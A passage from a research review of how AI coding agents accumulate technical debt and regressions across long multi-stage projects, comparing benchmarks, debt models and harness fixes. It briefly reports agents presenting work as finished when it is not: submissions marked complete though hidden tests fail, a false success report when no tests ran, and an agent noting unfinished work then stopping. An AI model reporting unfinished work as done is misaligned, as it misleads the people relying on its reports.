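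The most common problem, with 41,374 cases, was an overly broad exception handler, which catches every kind of error at once. Silent fallbacks often take this form, although a broad handler can also report the error properly. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote one that ignored any failure to load a data file, and a later commit fixed it within hours. The coding agent Devin added a web request without a time limit to another project in December 2024, and it was still there at the end of the study. Liu and colleagues don't report a separate survival rate for exception handlers.

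The study also doesn't compare AI code with human code, so it can't show that AI-written problems last unusually long. Many of the problems are minor, such as unused variables. The AI commits also removed slightly more maintainability problems (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but that the modifications were more often corrections than adaptations to new needs.

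Some debt is visible because developers admit it in comments. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, collected 6,540 distinct comments mentioning AI-generated code in public Python and JavaScript projects, dated November 2022 to July 2025. Only 81 also admitted debt, with markers such as "TODO" or "FIXME". In 34 of these, the developer was unsure whether the AI's code was right or complete, and in 22 the developer blamed the AI for a problem. One developer described a workaround: "ChatGPT suggested super().close() and it crashed so I added the if".

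The small number doesn't mean such debt is rare, because developers can't admit a problem they haven't noticed and often don't write down the ones they do notice. Al Mujahid and Imran also didn't measure how long the comments stayed in the code. For code written by people, Maipradit and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers eventually removed between 26% and 63% of admitted debt, depending on the project.

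### Stale fixes are almost unmeasured

Researchers have hardly measured stale fixes in agents' code, and none of the studies above counts the guards or fallbacks that remain after the original bug is fixed. A code checker can recognise a broad exception handler from its form, but a stale guard looks the same as a useful one. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know why the guard is there and whether that reason still holds.

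The best evidence on human developers comes from code comments that state the reason for a workaround. In ten open-source Java projects, Maipradit and colleagues found 133 comments saying that code was waiting for a particular issue to be resolved. Developers had already removed 93 of them, after a median of 42 days. Of the other 40, 10 were waiting for an issue that was already resolved. Developers removed some comments (probably only 30) after the issue was closed, about 53% of them on the same day and 13% more than a year later.

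A note can also go stale when the work it describes is done. *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments* (2021) gives an example from clusterfuzz, a Google project. A comment marked a parameter for removal after a refactoring. Developers removed the parameter, but the comment stayed for over a year.

The closest study of agents concerns outdated instructions. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three once-correct lines from real projects' standing instructions. They gave two models 22 small repair tasks with each line left stale, corrected or removed, for 732 runs in total. One line gave the command for running some tests in pyflow, a code-analysis tool, but the developers had since moved the tests to another folder.

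Agents used the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs. They still fixed the bug almost every time, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. In 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the repair ran no tests. Agents often passed the output through a second command to shorten it, and the system then reported success even though the test program had found no tests to run.

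No agent corrected the instruction file in any run, so the next session would have read the same outdated line. Deleting the line was worse than correcting it, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests and made as many tool calls as with the stale command. The other two lines caused no measurable extra work.

An outdated path in an instruction file soon produces an error because the agent reads the file at the start of every session, but a stale guard in the code may produce no error until somebody needs the behaviour it blocks. To test whether agents leave such guards behind, researchers could give an agent a program with a documented workaround, later ask it to fix the underlying cause, and check whether it also removes the workaround.

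## How debt compounds over many stages

A silent fallback or failing test stays in the code until someone removes it, and each later stage may add more. This debt compounds if it causes later stages to add more than they otherwise would, for example when an agent copies a faulty function into a new feature. If each stage adds about the same amount, the debt accumulates without compounding.

A simple model shows the difference. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any study:

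next debt = debt + *a* + *b* × debt − *r* × debt

Here *a* is the debt that every stage adds whatever the state of the code, *b* is the extra debt that each unit of existing debt causes, and *r* is the share of existing debt that the agent repairs. The table starts from zero debt, with *a* = 1:

| Stages completed | Accumulation only (*b* = 0, *r* = 0) | Compounding, much repair (*b* = 0.1, *r* = 0.3) | Compounding, little repair (*b* = 0.1, *r* = 0.02) |
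|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.9 | 45.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 5.0 | 259 |

If the agent repairs 30% of the debt at each stage, debt levels off at 5 units, where the agent repairs 1.5 units per stage and adds 1.5. If it repairs only 2%, debt reaches about 46 units after 20 stages and keeps growing faster. In both cases, each unit of existing debt causes the same amount of new debt per stage, *b*. Debt levels off only if the fraction repaired at each stage, *r*, is larger than *b*.

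After five stages, accumulation gives 5 and compounding with little repair gives 5.9. Few experiments could detect that difference. SWE-Maintain's gap grew from 4.0 to 7.2 points, which Pan and colleagues describe as compounding, but two equal losses of 4 points would have produced a gap of 8 without any compounding.

### How SWE-Milestone scores an agent

SWE-Milestone, which Deng and colleagues first released as EvoClaw, follows projects for longer. Its seven projects, which include scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and ripgrep (a text-search tool), have an average of 14 milestones each. The developers' version of a milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files on average, and a typical milestone would take a person an estimated one to three days. The agent can't resubmit a milestone, but it can repair the code while working on a later one. Its standing instructions are to run existing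 tests and avoid regressions.

For each milestone, the benchmark counts the new tests that should start passing ("required"), the new tests that do pass ("fixed"), and the old tests that should still pass but don't ("broken"). It combines them in three formulas:

- recall = fixed ÷ required
- precision = (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1)
- score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall measures how much of the new work the agent completed, and precision measures how safely it did so. The added 1 avoids dividing by zero when the agent neither fixes nor breaks anything. The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which stays low if either one is low.

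Suppose a milestone has 10 new tests, and the agent fixes 8 of them but breaks 3 old ones. Recall is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80, precision is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, and the score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 ÷ 1.55 = 0.77, or 77%. If the agent breaks 27 old tests instead of 3, precision falls to 9 ÷ 36 = 0.25 and the score to 38%.

An agent can easily break this many tests, because an average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 1% of the old tests (62) gets 100% recall, 22.5% precision and a score of 37%, so a score of 38% doesn't mean that an agent did 38% of the work.

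### From isolated to continuous runs

The best continuous score was 38.03%, compared with over 80% in isolation. The table breaks down the continuous results for some of the 15 combinations of model and harness, with the strict resolve rate in the last column:

| Model and harness | Recall | Precision | Score | Milestones resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 55.2% | 37.3% | 38.0% | 8.5% |
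| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 56.3% | 37.8% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 49.7% | 27.8% | 28.9% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 32.7% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 13.4% |

The isolated score is high partly because of how Deng and colleagues built the benchmark. Human annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone in isolation, looked at the tests it failed, and added missing details to the specification. They repeated this until leading models typically scored 80 to 90%. The isolated score is therefore weak evidence of how agents would handle ordinary, vaguer instructions. But the specifications are the same in both settings, so vague instructions alone can't explain the gap.

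The gap varied between projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had its largest gap on scikit-learn, where its score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. That project also has the most old tests to break, about 22,300 per milestone.

Deng and colleagues added up recall and precision over each run. For the stronger models, total recall grew in almost a straight line, so they kept completing new features at a fairly steady rate. Total precision levelled off, which means precision was very low in late milestones. Agents also completed fewer new features than in isolation. An average score of 80% in isolation requires an average recall of at least 67%, and no agent's average recall exceeded 56.3% in the continuous runs.

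In *EvoClaw*, Deng and Chen fitted a curve of the form *y* = *c*(1 − e^(−*kx*)) to the results so far and estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 would level off at a score of about 45% however long the project continued. This curve always flattens out at *c* when *k* is positive, so the fit can be used to estimate where a ceiling would be, but not to test whether there is one.

### Why independent errors can't explain the drop

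Independent errors make a long run of successes unlikely, but they don't lower the average score per milestone. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of 14 milestones has about a 4% chance of completing them all (0.8 to the 14th power), but it still completes 80% of them on average. In SWE-Milestone, the average fell by more than half, so something must carry over from one milestone to the next.

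Unrepaired regressions fit the pattern better than the long, compacted conversation, which also carries over between stages. The conversation should make new features harder to complete late in a run, but recall grew at a nearly steady rate.

These regressions don't have to compound to produce a drop of this size. The lists of old tests come from the developers' code, so a test that the agent breaks once and never repairs seems to count as broken at every later milestone too. Consider an invented agent that passes all 10 new tests at each milestone, always breaks five more old ones, and never repairs any:

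| Milestone | Old tests broken so far | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 69% | 81% |
| 5 | 25 | 31% | 47% |
| 10 | 50 | 18% | 31% |
| 14 | 70 | 14% | 24% |

This hypothetical agent would score 81% on every milestone in isolation, but it averages 42% over all 14 in sequence, close to the best real result. It does the same amount of damage at each milestone and never gets worse at new features. The drop in scores from isolated to sequential work is therefore strong evidence that damage accumulates, but it can't show by itself that debt compounds.

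The other trends don't settle whether debt compounds either. Scores fell at later milestones and at those that depended on more earlier ones, and agents fully resolved hardly any milestones beyond the earliest, but the hypothetical agent would show the same decline. A rise in new faults per milestone or a slowdown in new features would be evidence of compounding, though the nearly straight line for recall counts against a large slowdown.

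Evidence from the agents' effort is also mixed. Deng and colleagues divided the number of turns an agent took on a milestone in a continuous run by the number it took in isolation. The ratio fell to about 0.83 in the first half of a run, probably because the agents already knew the project, and rose sharply near the end. Accumulated debt could explain the late rise, but the agents behaved very differently by then, with some still editing the same files and others giving up early.

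### Following an error chain

An error chain is the history of one test from when it starts failing until it passes again or the run ends. Deng and colleagues traced these chains for Claude Opus 4.6.

One regression occurred in Apache Dubbo, a Java framework that lets programs call each other over a network. Dubbo passes each incoming parameter along a chain of resolvers until one accepts it. A milestone required the last resolver to stop converting data streams. The developers made it accept streams without converting them, but the agent made it reject streams. No other resolver could handle them, so three tests that had passed now failed.

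The next table continues the story with invented events for one of those tests, using the researchers' categories:

| Milestone | What happens to the test | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | It fails after the agent's change | Root cause |
| 5 and 6 | It still fails | Inherited |
| 7 | It doesn't run, because the code no longer compiles | Missing |
| 8 | It runs again and fails | Inherited |
| 9 | It passes, because the agent has corrected the resolver | Healed |

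Another category covers failures caused by an unrelated change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the agent's code with the developers' and sorted the root causes. Logic errors, where the agent changed the right thing incorrectly, caused about 57% of all events in the chains. The rest came from missing components and unnecessary changes.

Inherited failures and missing tests made up a growing share of events as the runs went on. Accumulation would produce this pattern, because old failures recur at each milestone and soon outnumber new ones. Deng and Chen's evidence shows agents adding regressions faster than they repair them, which is also accumulation, although they describe it as debt compounding faster than agents can repair it.

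In chains that began with a logic error, tests that no longer ran made up 17% of all events, while inherited failures made up 12%. One compile error can stop thousands of tests, even if the behaviour they check is fine and the repair takes one line. The score treats a test that stops with an error as broken, so a small fault can affect the score as much as widespread damage.

However, broken builds can't explain most of the drop. If a whole program doesn't compile, its new tests can't run, and recall for that milestone is zero. The best agents had an average recall above 55%, so their code must have compiled at many milestones. A narrower fault that stops only some test files could still lower precision sharply. Rescoring the runs after repairing only the build errors would show how much.

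### The same comparison with chains of pull requests

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 963 pull requests from six Python projects, arranged in 168 chains of 3 to 11 each. Its benchmark, SWE-STEPS, reports test failures to the agent and allows up to three rounds of work on each pull request, so faults are less likely to go unnoticed than in SWE-Maintain.

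They tested five models on a subset of 15 chains with 80 pull requests. In the sequential runs, the agent's conversation carried over along with its code:

| Model | Isolated | Sequential | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 43.8% | −22.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.3% | 31.3% | −20.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.8% | 32.5% | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 43.8% | −10.0 |
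| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.3% | 48.8% | −7.5 |

Shastry and colleagues conclude that isolated tests overstate agents' ability by up to 20 percentage points. On average, success was 14 points lower when agents handled requests in sequence than in isolation. Across the five models, agents completed 57 fewer requests in sequence, and 34 of those were in two chains from sqlglot, a library for translating database queries. Without sqlglot, success fell from 56% to 48%. Agents did better in sequence in six of the 30 combinations of model and project. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed all 10 requests for the package manager Conan in sequence, but only eight in isolation.

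Much of the loss came from the agent working on the wrong request, not from bad code. Gemini 3 Pro classified 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures in the sequential runs as cases where the agent worked on an earlier request again instead of the current one. In pandas, a data-analysis library, the agent was supposed to fix `json_normalize`, but it mistook test output left over from an earlier request for the current task and rewrote the earlier feature. Clearing the old output would probably have prevented this without any change to the code.

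In SWE-STEPS, agents in isolated runs could also see the repository's structure, while agents in sequential runs had to find the relevant files themselves. The paper shows that working in sequence is harder, but because of this difference it can't show how much of the added difficulty comes from debt.

Shastry and colleagues also found that the agents tended to add more complexity than the developers did. But in Haystack, a framework for AI applications, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven requests in sequence, compared with only five in isolation, even though SonarQube's estimate of technical debt ended the sequence well above the level for the developers' code.

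### Does existing damage cause more?

The best evidence that failures compound comes from experiments that give an agent the same task on faulty and sound code. In SWE-Maintain, agents scored 7.6 percentage points lower on new tasks when they started from faulty code. The gap was still 4.4 points (95% interval 1.0 to 7.7) when the only failures were wrong results, with no missing names or mismatched interfaces. So an existing fault can make a new one more likely even if the code runs normally.

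In BOBA's paired runs, an unnoticed fault raised the failure rate on the next request by 9 to 19 percentage points. If debt is the number of failed requests, *b* was roughly 0.09 to 0.19 at the next stage.

One failure makes later failures more likely, but the effect probably fades after the next request. Agents in BOBA failed about 5% of requests given one at a time. If each failure added 9 to 19 points to the failure rate at every later request, the average failure rate over a chain of 20 requests would be between 13% and 41%. Across ten models, it was about 9%. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that agents repair some faults or that many faults don't affect most later requests.

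Whether debt becomes unmanageable depends on repair, and agents often leave faults in place even when they have the original request. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 attempts that an agent had submitted as complete although hidden tests still failed. They gave each unfinished attempt and the original request to five newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Kimi K2.8 Preview, without mentioning the failure.

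On tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, success was 20.6 to 53.5 points lower when models inherited code than when the same models started afresh. In 58.9 to 88.2% of failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. One agent looked at the inherited changes, ran the package's tests and submitted without editing anything. When it started afresh, its code passed all 11 tests that the inherited code failed.

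These agents were redoing a task that someone else had left unfinished. An agent with a new request has even less reason to look for old faults, so it probably fixes them less often. The inherited attempts were also nearly right. The typical one passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, which makes the remaining faults hard to spot.

Telling agents about a failure doesn't guarantee that they'll repair it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models feedback on which stated requirements their code didn't meet. The models repaired only 15.4% of failed stages within two corrective revisions. But the strongest model completed 72.1% of the 61 tasks, so good agents can keep a project working through several rounds of changes when somebody reports their mistakes.

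There is less evidence that code debt compounds, and most of it comes from studies of human developers. In *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt* (2022), Levén, Broman and colleagues asked 29 developers to extend small systems built for the experiment, half of which contained deliberate debt. In the indebted systems, developers were more likely to rewrite functions that already existed, choose unhelpful names and add other problems that SonarQube detects. They could have written clean code in either kind of system, so the existing code must have influenced them.

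Levén and colleagues suggest that developers may take poor code as a sign that carelessness is acceptable, or may copy it without thinking. An agent can at least copy poor code, as Claude Code did when it reused its own faulty `splitlines()` call in python_unidiff. But studies of whole projects don't always find the effect. Digkas and colleagues (2020), cited by Levén and colleagues, found that open-source projects added code debt at a mostly steady rate, with a few spikes.

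Most measurements of code debt from agents show that it accumulates, but not whether it compounds. In SlopCodeBench, erosion rises by an average of 0.026 per stage, but this average doesn't show whether badly eroded programs go on to erode faster. Deng and colleagues describe an agent working on Nushell, a command-line shell, that changed part of an error record from a structured type to plain text. All the new tests passed, but later code could no longer easily act on the type. They argue that debt like this compounds across milestones, but they don't trace a later failure to it.

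In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to compare how fast debt grows in agents' and developers' code across the releases of established open-source projects. Agents will fix old issues, starting each one from the developers' code at the time, so the debt an agent adds in one task will not affect its next. The study can therefore compare how much debt agents and developers add, but it cannot show whether agents' debt leads them to add more. To test that, researchers could copy an agent's program after ten stages, refactor one copy without changing its behaviour, and have the agent continue from both.

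## Why agents let a codebase decay, and what has been tried

Debt grows when agents add faults and shortcuts faster than they remove them. Researchers and programmers have proposed several causes, more than one of which could be true. Agents may forget earlier design decisions, search too little of the code, lose track of requirements, or fail to check that older behaviour still works. Their training may also reward them only for finishing the current task. The best way to test a cause is to remove it and see whether the code holds up better, but much of the evidence comes from comparing agents that differ in many ways at once.

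### No memory of earlier design decisions

An agent in a new session can undo a design without knowing there was a reason for it. In *Harness engineering*, an account of a product that OpenAI built with Codex, Lopopolo (2026) compares the agent to a new employee who joins three months after the team settled a design question on Slack. The developer of KubeStellar Console reports in an article for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) that coding agents quietly overwrote design choices from the day before.

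Agents try to rebuild the context they have lost. In a SWE-Milestone run that Deng and colleagues examined closely, Claude Opus 4.6 read and searched most at the start of each milestone and just after its harness compacted the conversation.

Missing memory is probably not the main cause of decay. In FeatureArc, agents had received every earlier specification in the same session and still almost never noticed their earlier errors. Old information can also mislead an agent. In SWE-STEPS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistook leftover test output for its current task. In RepoReuse, giving agents a short list of functions and encouraging them to use those functions helped where giving them the full source code didn't. Memory therefore seems to help only when it is short and relevant.

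A cleaner test would give some agents an accurate summary of past design decisions and others an equally long summary of something irrelevant. If both groups broke the same number of things, forgotten decisions would not be the cause.

### Searching too little of the code

To change a function safely, an agent has to find the code that depends on it. In a large program it can't read everything, so it has to decide when to stop looking.

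Deng and colleagues counted how often agents in SWE-Milestone read or searched the code. Within the same harness, models that explored more tended to score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two best models in Claude Code, used helper agents to study the code and ran over 7,000 exploration commands.

This is a correlation, and a stronger model may both explore more and write better code without one causing the other. The results for Google's models also fit the pattern poorly. Deng and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Pro explored too little, since it took only 676 turns per project. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 1,208 and Gemini 3 Flash took 1,512, but all three scored between 23% and 24.3%.

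Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, looked more directly at where agents go wrong. They compared the files and functions that agents read and edited with those that the developers had changed. The tasks were isolated ones from SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, and from PolyBench Verified, which also covers Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The table shows the failures of GPT-5, a 2025 model, in a harness called SWE-Agent:

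| How the attempt failed | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Opened too few of the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but missed the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Read the right functions but edited other code | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions, but incorrectly | 68.1% | 31.2% |

Trouble finding and reading the code accounted for 11% of failures on SWE-bench Verified and 60% on PolyBench Verified. The effect of poor search may therefore vary widely between codebases. The method behind these figures counts a valid fix as a miss if it is in a different place from the reference fix.

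These numbers provide little evidence about regressions, however, because Kim and colleagues checked whether agents found the code that had to change. Regressions often appear in code that should have stayed the same but depended on what changed. To test whether poor search causes regressions, researchers could make the same model look up all dependent code before each edit. If it still introduced as many regressions, poor search would not be the cause. RepoReuse gives some reason to doubt that it is, because its agents did not always reuse functions they had looked at.

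### Late and forgotten requirements

A design can be sensible when the agent chooses it and wrong two requests later, as happens in SlopCodeBench. Researchers can measure this effect by giving agents the same specification either all at once or piece by piece. *When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang), as cited in *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found that agents followed a specification less faithfully when they received it gradually.

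Late requirements can't explain all of the damage. In *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents built a computer game over several days from a specification that was complete at the start and never changed. The agents recorded 81 issues, 17 of which came back after a later change broke behaviour that a test had already confirmed.

Agents also break requirements they were given earlier. In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds a web server from a specification and then receives up to 100 requests, each combining five changes such as adding a field or renaming a type of record. Without feedback, a run ends at the first failed test. The best of seven open-weight models, GLM-5, got through an average of 6.2 rounds, counting the initial build.

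A common mistake was to accept an empty value in a field where the instructions did not allow one. The instructions stayed in a file in the agent's working directory, so it could have reread them at any time. Sobal and colleagues think agents give instructions less attention as the conversation grows.

Forgetting may explain why the stronger models failed, but four of the seven models averaged fewer than 1.5 rounds in every harness. They failed before they had much to forget, which looks more like careless reading or weak programming. Repeating the relevant instruction just before each request would help distinguish these explanations. If agents failed just as often with the reminder, forgetting would not be the cause.

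### Rewards for the current task

A model learns to do what its training rewards. If the reward depends only on passing the tests for one isolated task, a quick patch that passes gets the same reward as a good design, and the model never has to work with its own code later. Benchmarks that score isolated tasks also give companies no incentive to favor good design when they choose which model to release.

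The main evidence that this affects maintenance is a comparison in SWE-Milestone between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, a version tuned for coding. Both ran in the Codex harness at the same effort setting, and the general model did much better:

| Model | Recall (new features) | Precision (safety of changes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 20.9% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 26.7% | 12.7% | 13.5% |
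| GPT-5.3-Codex | 49.7% | 27.8% | 28.9% |

Deng and colleagues suggest that tuning a model for isolated coding tasks does not necessarily help it maintain a program. An unfamiliar harness is unlikely to explain the gap. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company trains its Codex models for the Codex harness. The tuned version should therefore have had an advantage in that harness.

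But the results only partly fit this explanation. A model that had learned to finish the current task regardless of the damage should add new features well and break old ones. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse both at adding new features and at keeping old ones working, by about the same proportion, although its own earlier damage may have made new features harder to add. It also rarely ran tests, which could account for much of its low score. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, was also tuned for coding but beat the general model, so tuning for code does not always cause the problem.

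A proper test of whether the training reward causes the decay would train two copies of one model on the same tasks. One copy would be rewarded only for the current task, and the other also for how well later tasks on its code turned out. If both copies left equally maintainable code, the reward would not be the cause.

### Asking for cleaner code

Changing an agent's prompt is much easier than changing its training. If agents write poor code only because nobody asks for better code, asking should help. Orlanski and colleagues tried this in SlopCodeBench with two alternatives to their standard prompt. One lists kinds of bloat and over-engineering to avoid, and the other tells the agent to write a plan before coding.

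| Model | Prompt | Passed all tests so far | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Against bloat | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plan first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Against bloat | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
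| GPT-5.4 | Plan first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Against bloat | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The prompt against bloat cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human projects' average of 0.34. So the model can spread complexity across smaller functions, but usually doesn't unless asked.

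GPT-5.5's strict score fell at the same time, from 14.8% of stages (29) to 9.2% (18). This drop is probably exaggerated. The standard result for each model comes from its best run, so using an average run would have shown a smaller drop. A test that fails early also counts against every later stage of the same problem, so a few early mistakes can make many stages fail. GPT-5.5's success on the core tests fell much less, from 66.8% to 63.3%, and GPT-5.3-Codex kept its strict score with the same prompt. Cleaner code may not have to reduce success, but it didn't raise the strict score of any of the three models.

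The prompts mostly reduced how much bad structure the code started with, without changing how fast it decayed. On average, the code still got worse by 1.3 percentage points per stage. Only GPT-5.4, when given the prompt against bloat, produced code that was in better shape at the last stage than at the first. One exception among three models is too little to show that prompts can stop the decay, but it shows that an agent can extend its own program without making it worse.

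### Too little testing of older behaviour

An agent that tests only its new feature won't notice what else it has broken. Deng and colleagues found that agents in SWE-Milestone scored highest when they ran tests and re-edited the same files moderately often. Agents scored lowest when they kept re-editing the same files and seldom ran tests.

This too is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since an agent whose code is already badly broken will keep editing the same files to fix it. Deng and colleagues also report that too much testing goes with lower scores, but their example, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only about one point below the other two Gemini models.

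Kim and colleagues found the same kind of repeated editing in isolated tasks. They examined 914 failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 29% of them, the agent had edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived. In five cases, the agent wrote a patch identical to the developers' and then undid it with later edits. All five patches passed when the researchers submitted them, so an agent with a reliable test could have stopped before undoing them.

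Inadequate testing has stronger experimental support than any other explanation. In BOBA, agents did better on the next request when the developers' tests for earlier ones were in the repository. StaminaBench shows a larger effect when agents receive test results and may try each request up to three times. GLM-5 lasted 57 rounds on average when it saw detailed error messages, but only 10.7 when it was told only that something had failed. Qwen3.5-122B lasted 39.4 and 2.8 rounds under the same two conditions. These tests cover the new requests as well as the old behaviour, so only part of the gain can come from catching regressions.

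Running more tests is not enough, since BOBA's agents nearly always ran some before they submitted. Agents also need tests that cover the behaviour they might break, and they have to take failures seriously. This explanation would be wrong if agents still did as much damage when they had a complete set of tests for old behaviour and could not submit until every test passed. Code that passes all these tests could still be hard to change.

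### StateHarness and its written memory

Zou and colleagues built StateHarness to address both poor memory and poor search. It adds written records to an existing coding agent. While working, the agent notes its current theory of the problem, its findings and decisions, the links it has discovered between parts of the code, and the approaches that have failed. StateHarness puts the most recent notes into a short brief for the agent to consult.

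Before the agent changes a function's interface or deletes a file, the harness searches for callers, tests and documentation that the change may affect. The agent inspects them and records what it did about each. If the agent seems stuck, for example because it keeps rereading one file, a separate session of the model searches the full record for anything the agent has overlooked.

Zou and colleagues compared Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 with and without these additions. RefactorBench is a set of refactoring tasks, which they arranged in chains. ChainSWE is the benchmark of related bugs described earlier.

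| Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: chains completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench: follow-up checks passed | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: regressions | 16 | 23 |
| ChainSWE: inconsistencies left behind | 60 | 43 |
| ChainSWE: average time | 300 seconds | 383 seconds |

The gains are modest and may be partly luck, since one extra chain out of 17 would account for the difference in completed chains. The follow-up checks, which test whether the agent updated everything connected to a change, give clearer evidence that it finished more of its work. It did better on imports (by 11.7 points) and documentation (by 9.1), but no better on calls to the changed functions, even though the harness had searched for those calls.

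Regressions rose by almost half. This counts somewhat against the theory that agents break things mainly because they forget, although the agent also fixed more bugs and so had more chances to break something. The experiment is also a weak test of memory between sessions, because the agent received all the bugs in a chain in one request and fixed them in one continuous run.

In one chain from sqlglot, the records did help. Both versions of the agent found the same cause for a bug and made a broad change to shared code. Plain Claude Code stopped once the tests for the feature passed, but its change had broken ten other tests. The agent with StateHarness reran a wider set, found that a test for a different database now failed, and narrowed its change until everything passed. The improvement came as much from testing old behaviour as from keeping records of it.

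A written reminder doesn't help if the agent can ignore it. In another task, the agent had to reproduce a compression method from a research paper. It recorded that its results missed the target and needed more work, then finished without doing any.

### Harness-of-Harness and its separate tester

Harness-of-Harness has a different session decide whether work is finished. It runs an ordinary coding agent in three roles, one after another. A planner chooses a small piece of work that must both repair known problems and add something new. A developer writes the code. A tester then examines a frozen copy that it can't edit and reports what works and what doesn't. The planner reads the report, and the cycle starts again.

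Yan and colleagues tested this on 45 tasks from GameCraft-Bench, in which agents build small computer games. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 71.5 out of 100 after three cycles. Working alone, it scored 49.6 after one pass and 58.2 after three. Extra compute doesn't explain the gap, because the agent scored 64.8 after two cycles, which used fewer tokens than three passes alone.

They also removed one part of the system at a time:

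| Version | Score after three cycles |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 71.5 |
| Planner doesn't see earlier test reports | 65.2 |
| Agent rebuilds the game from nothing in each cycle | 63.7 |
| Plan stays the same after the first cycle | 63.4 |

This comes closer to isolating causes than the other evidence on these systems. Information about earlier failures raised scores by about six points, which fits the view that agents lack feedback. The agents also did better when they built on their own code than when they started over, so for these games the benefit of the existing code outweighed any debt it contained. But the score measures how a game plays and looks, not whether the code became harder to change, and the agents went through only three cycles.

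Fusepoint, the first-person shooter that took agents several days to build, is a longer trial. Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol worked through 70 cycles. People supplied a requirements document, a game engine, tools for finding or generating artwork and sound, and written guidance on appearance and testing, then stepped in only to restore network or model access. By the end, the agents had closed 65 of the 81 recorded issues. The backlog grew while they were building the basics and began to shrink only when they added fewer features, so they caught up on repairs partly because they were doing less work that could create new issues.

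Yan and colleagues designed the system they were testing. They used it to build Fusepoint, a five-minute mission with 18 enemies, but did not build the same mission with an ordinary agent for comparison.

### EvoX Genesis and its directory contracts

*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoX Genesis, which divides the project as well as the work. Files called contracts, kept in the program's directories, record what each part must provide to the others. An agent responsible for one directory starts with the contracts on the path from the top of the project down to that directory. It can hand smaller jobs to agents further down.

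Each agent works in a separate copy of the codebase, and the agent above it reviews the result against the tests and the contracts before accepting it. The conversation then disappears, but the accepted code, contracts and tests remain, with a record of every version, so the next agent has both the program and a way to check it.

In the largest trial, agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a C compiler from scratch. After 123 hours and 1,019 agent sessions, they had about 220,000 lines of Rust, and the model had cost $44. The compiler passed all 220 cases in one standard test suite. On a fixed set of 100 randomly generated programs, it passed 61 at first and 93 after repairs, and a later revision still passed those 93. The other seven programs also timed out with an established compiler.

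In a second project, software for drawing 3D graphics in a web browser, the agents fixed 39 failing pages in one of its test suites between two versions and broke five others. In SWE-Milestone, by contrast, agents added regressions faster than they repaired them. Directory contracts may explain the difference, but the tests may too. Compilers and browser graphics have public test suites with hundreds or thousands of cases, from which agents can see exactly what to fix, while most programs have nothing comparable.

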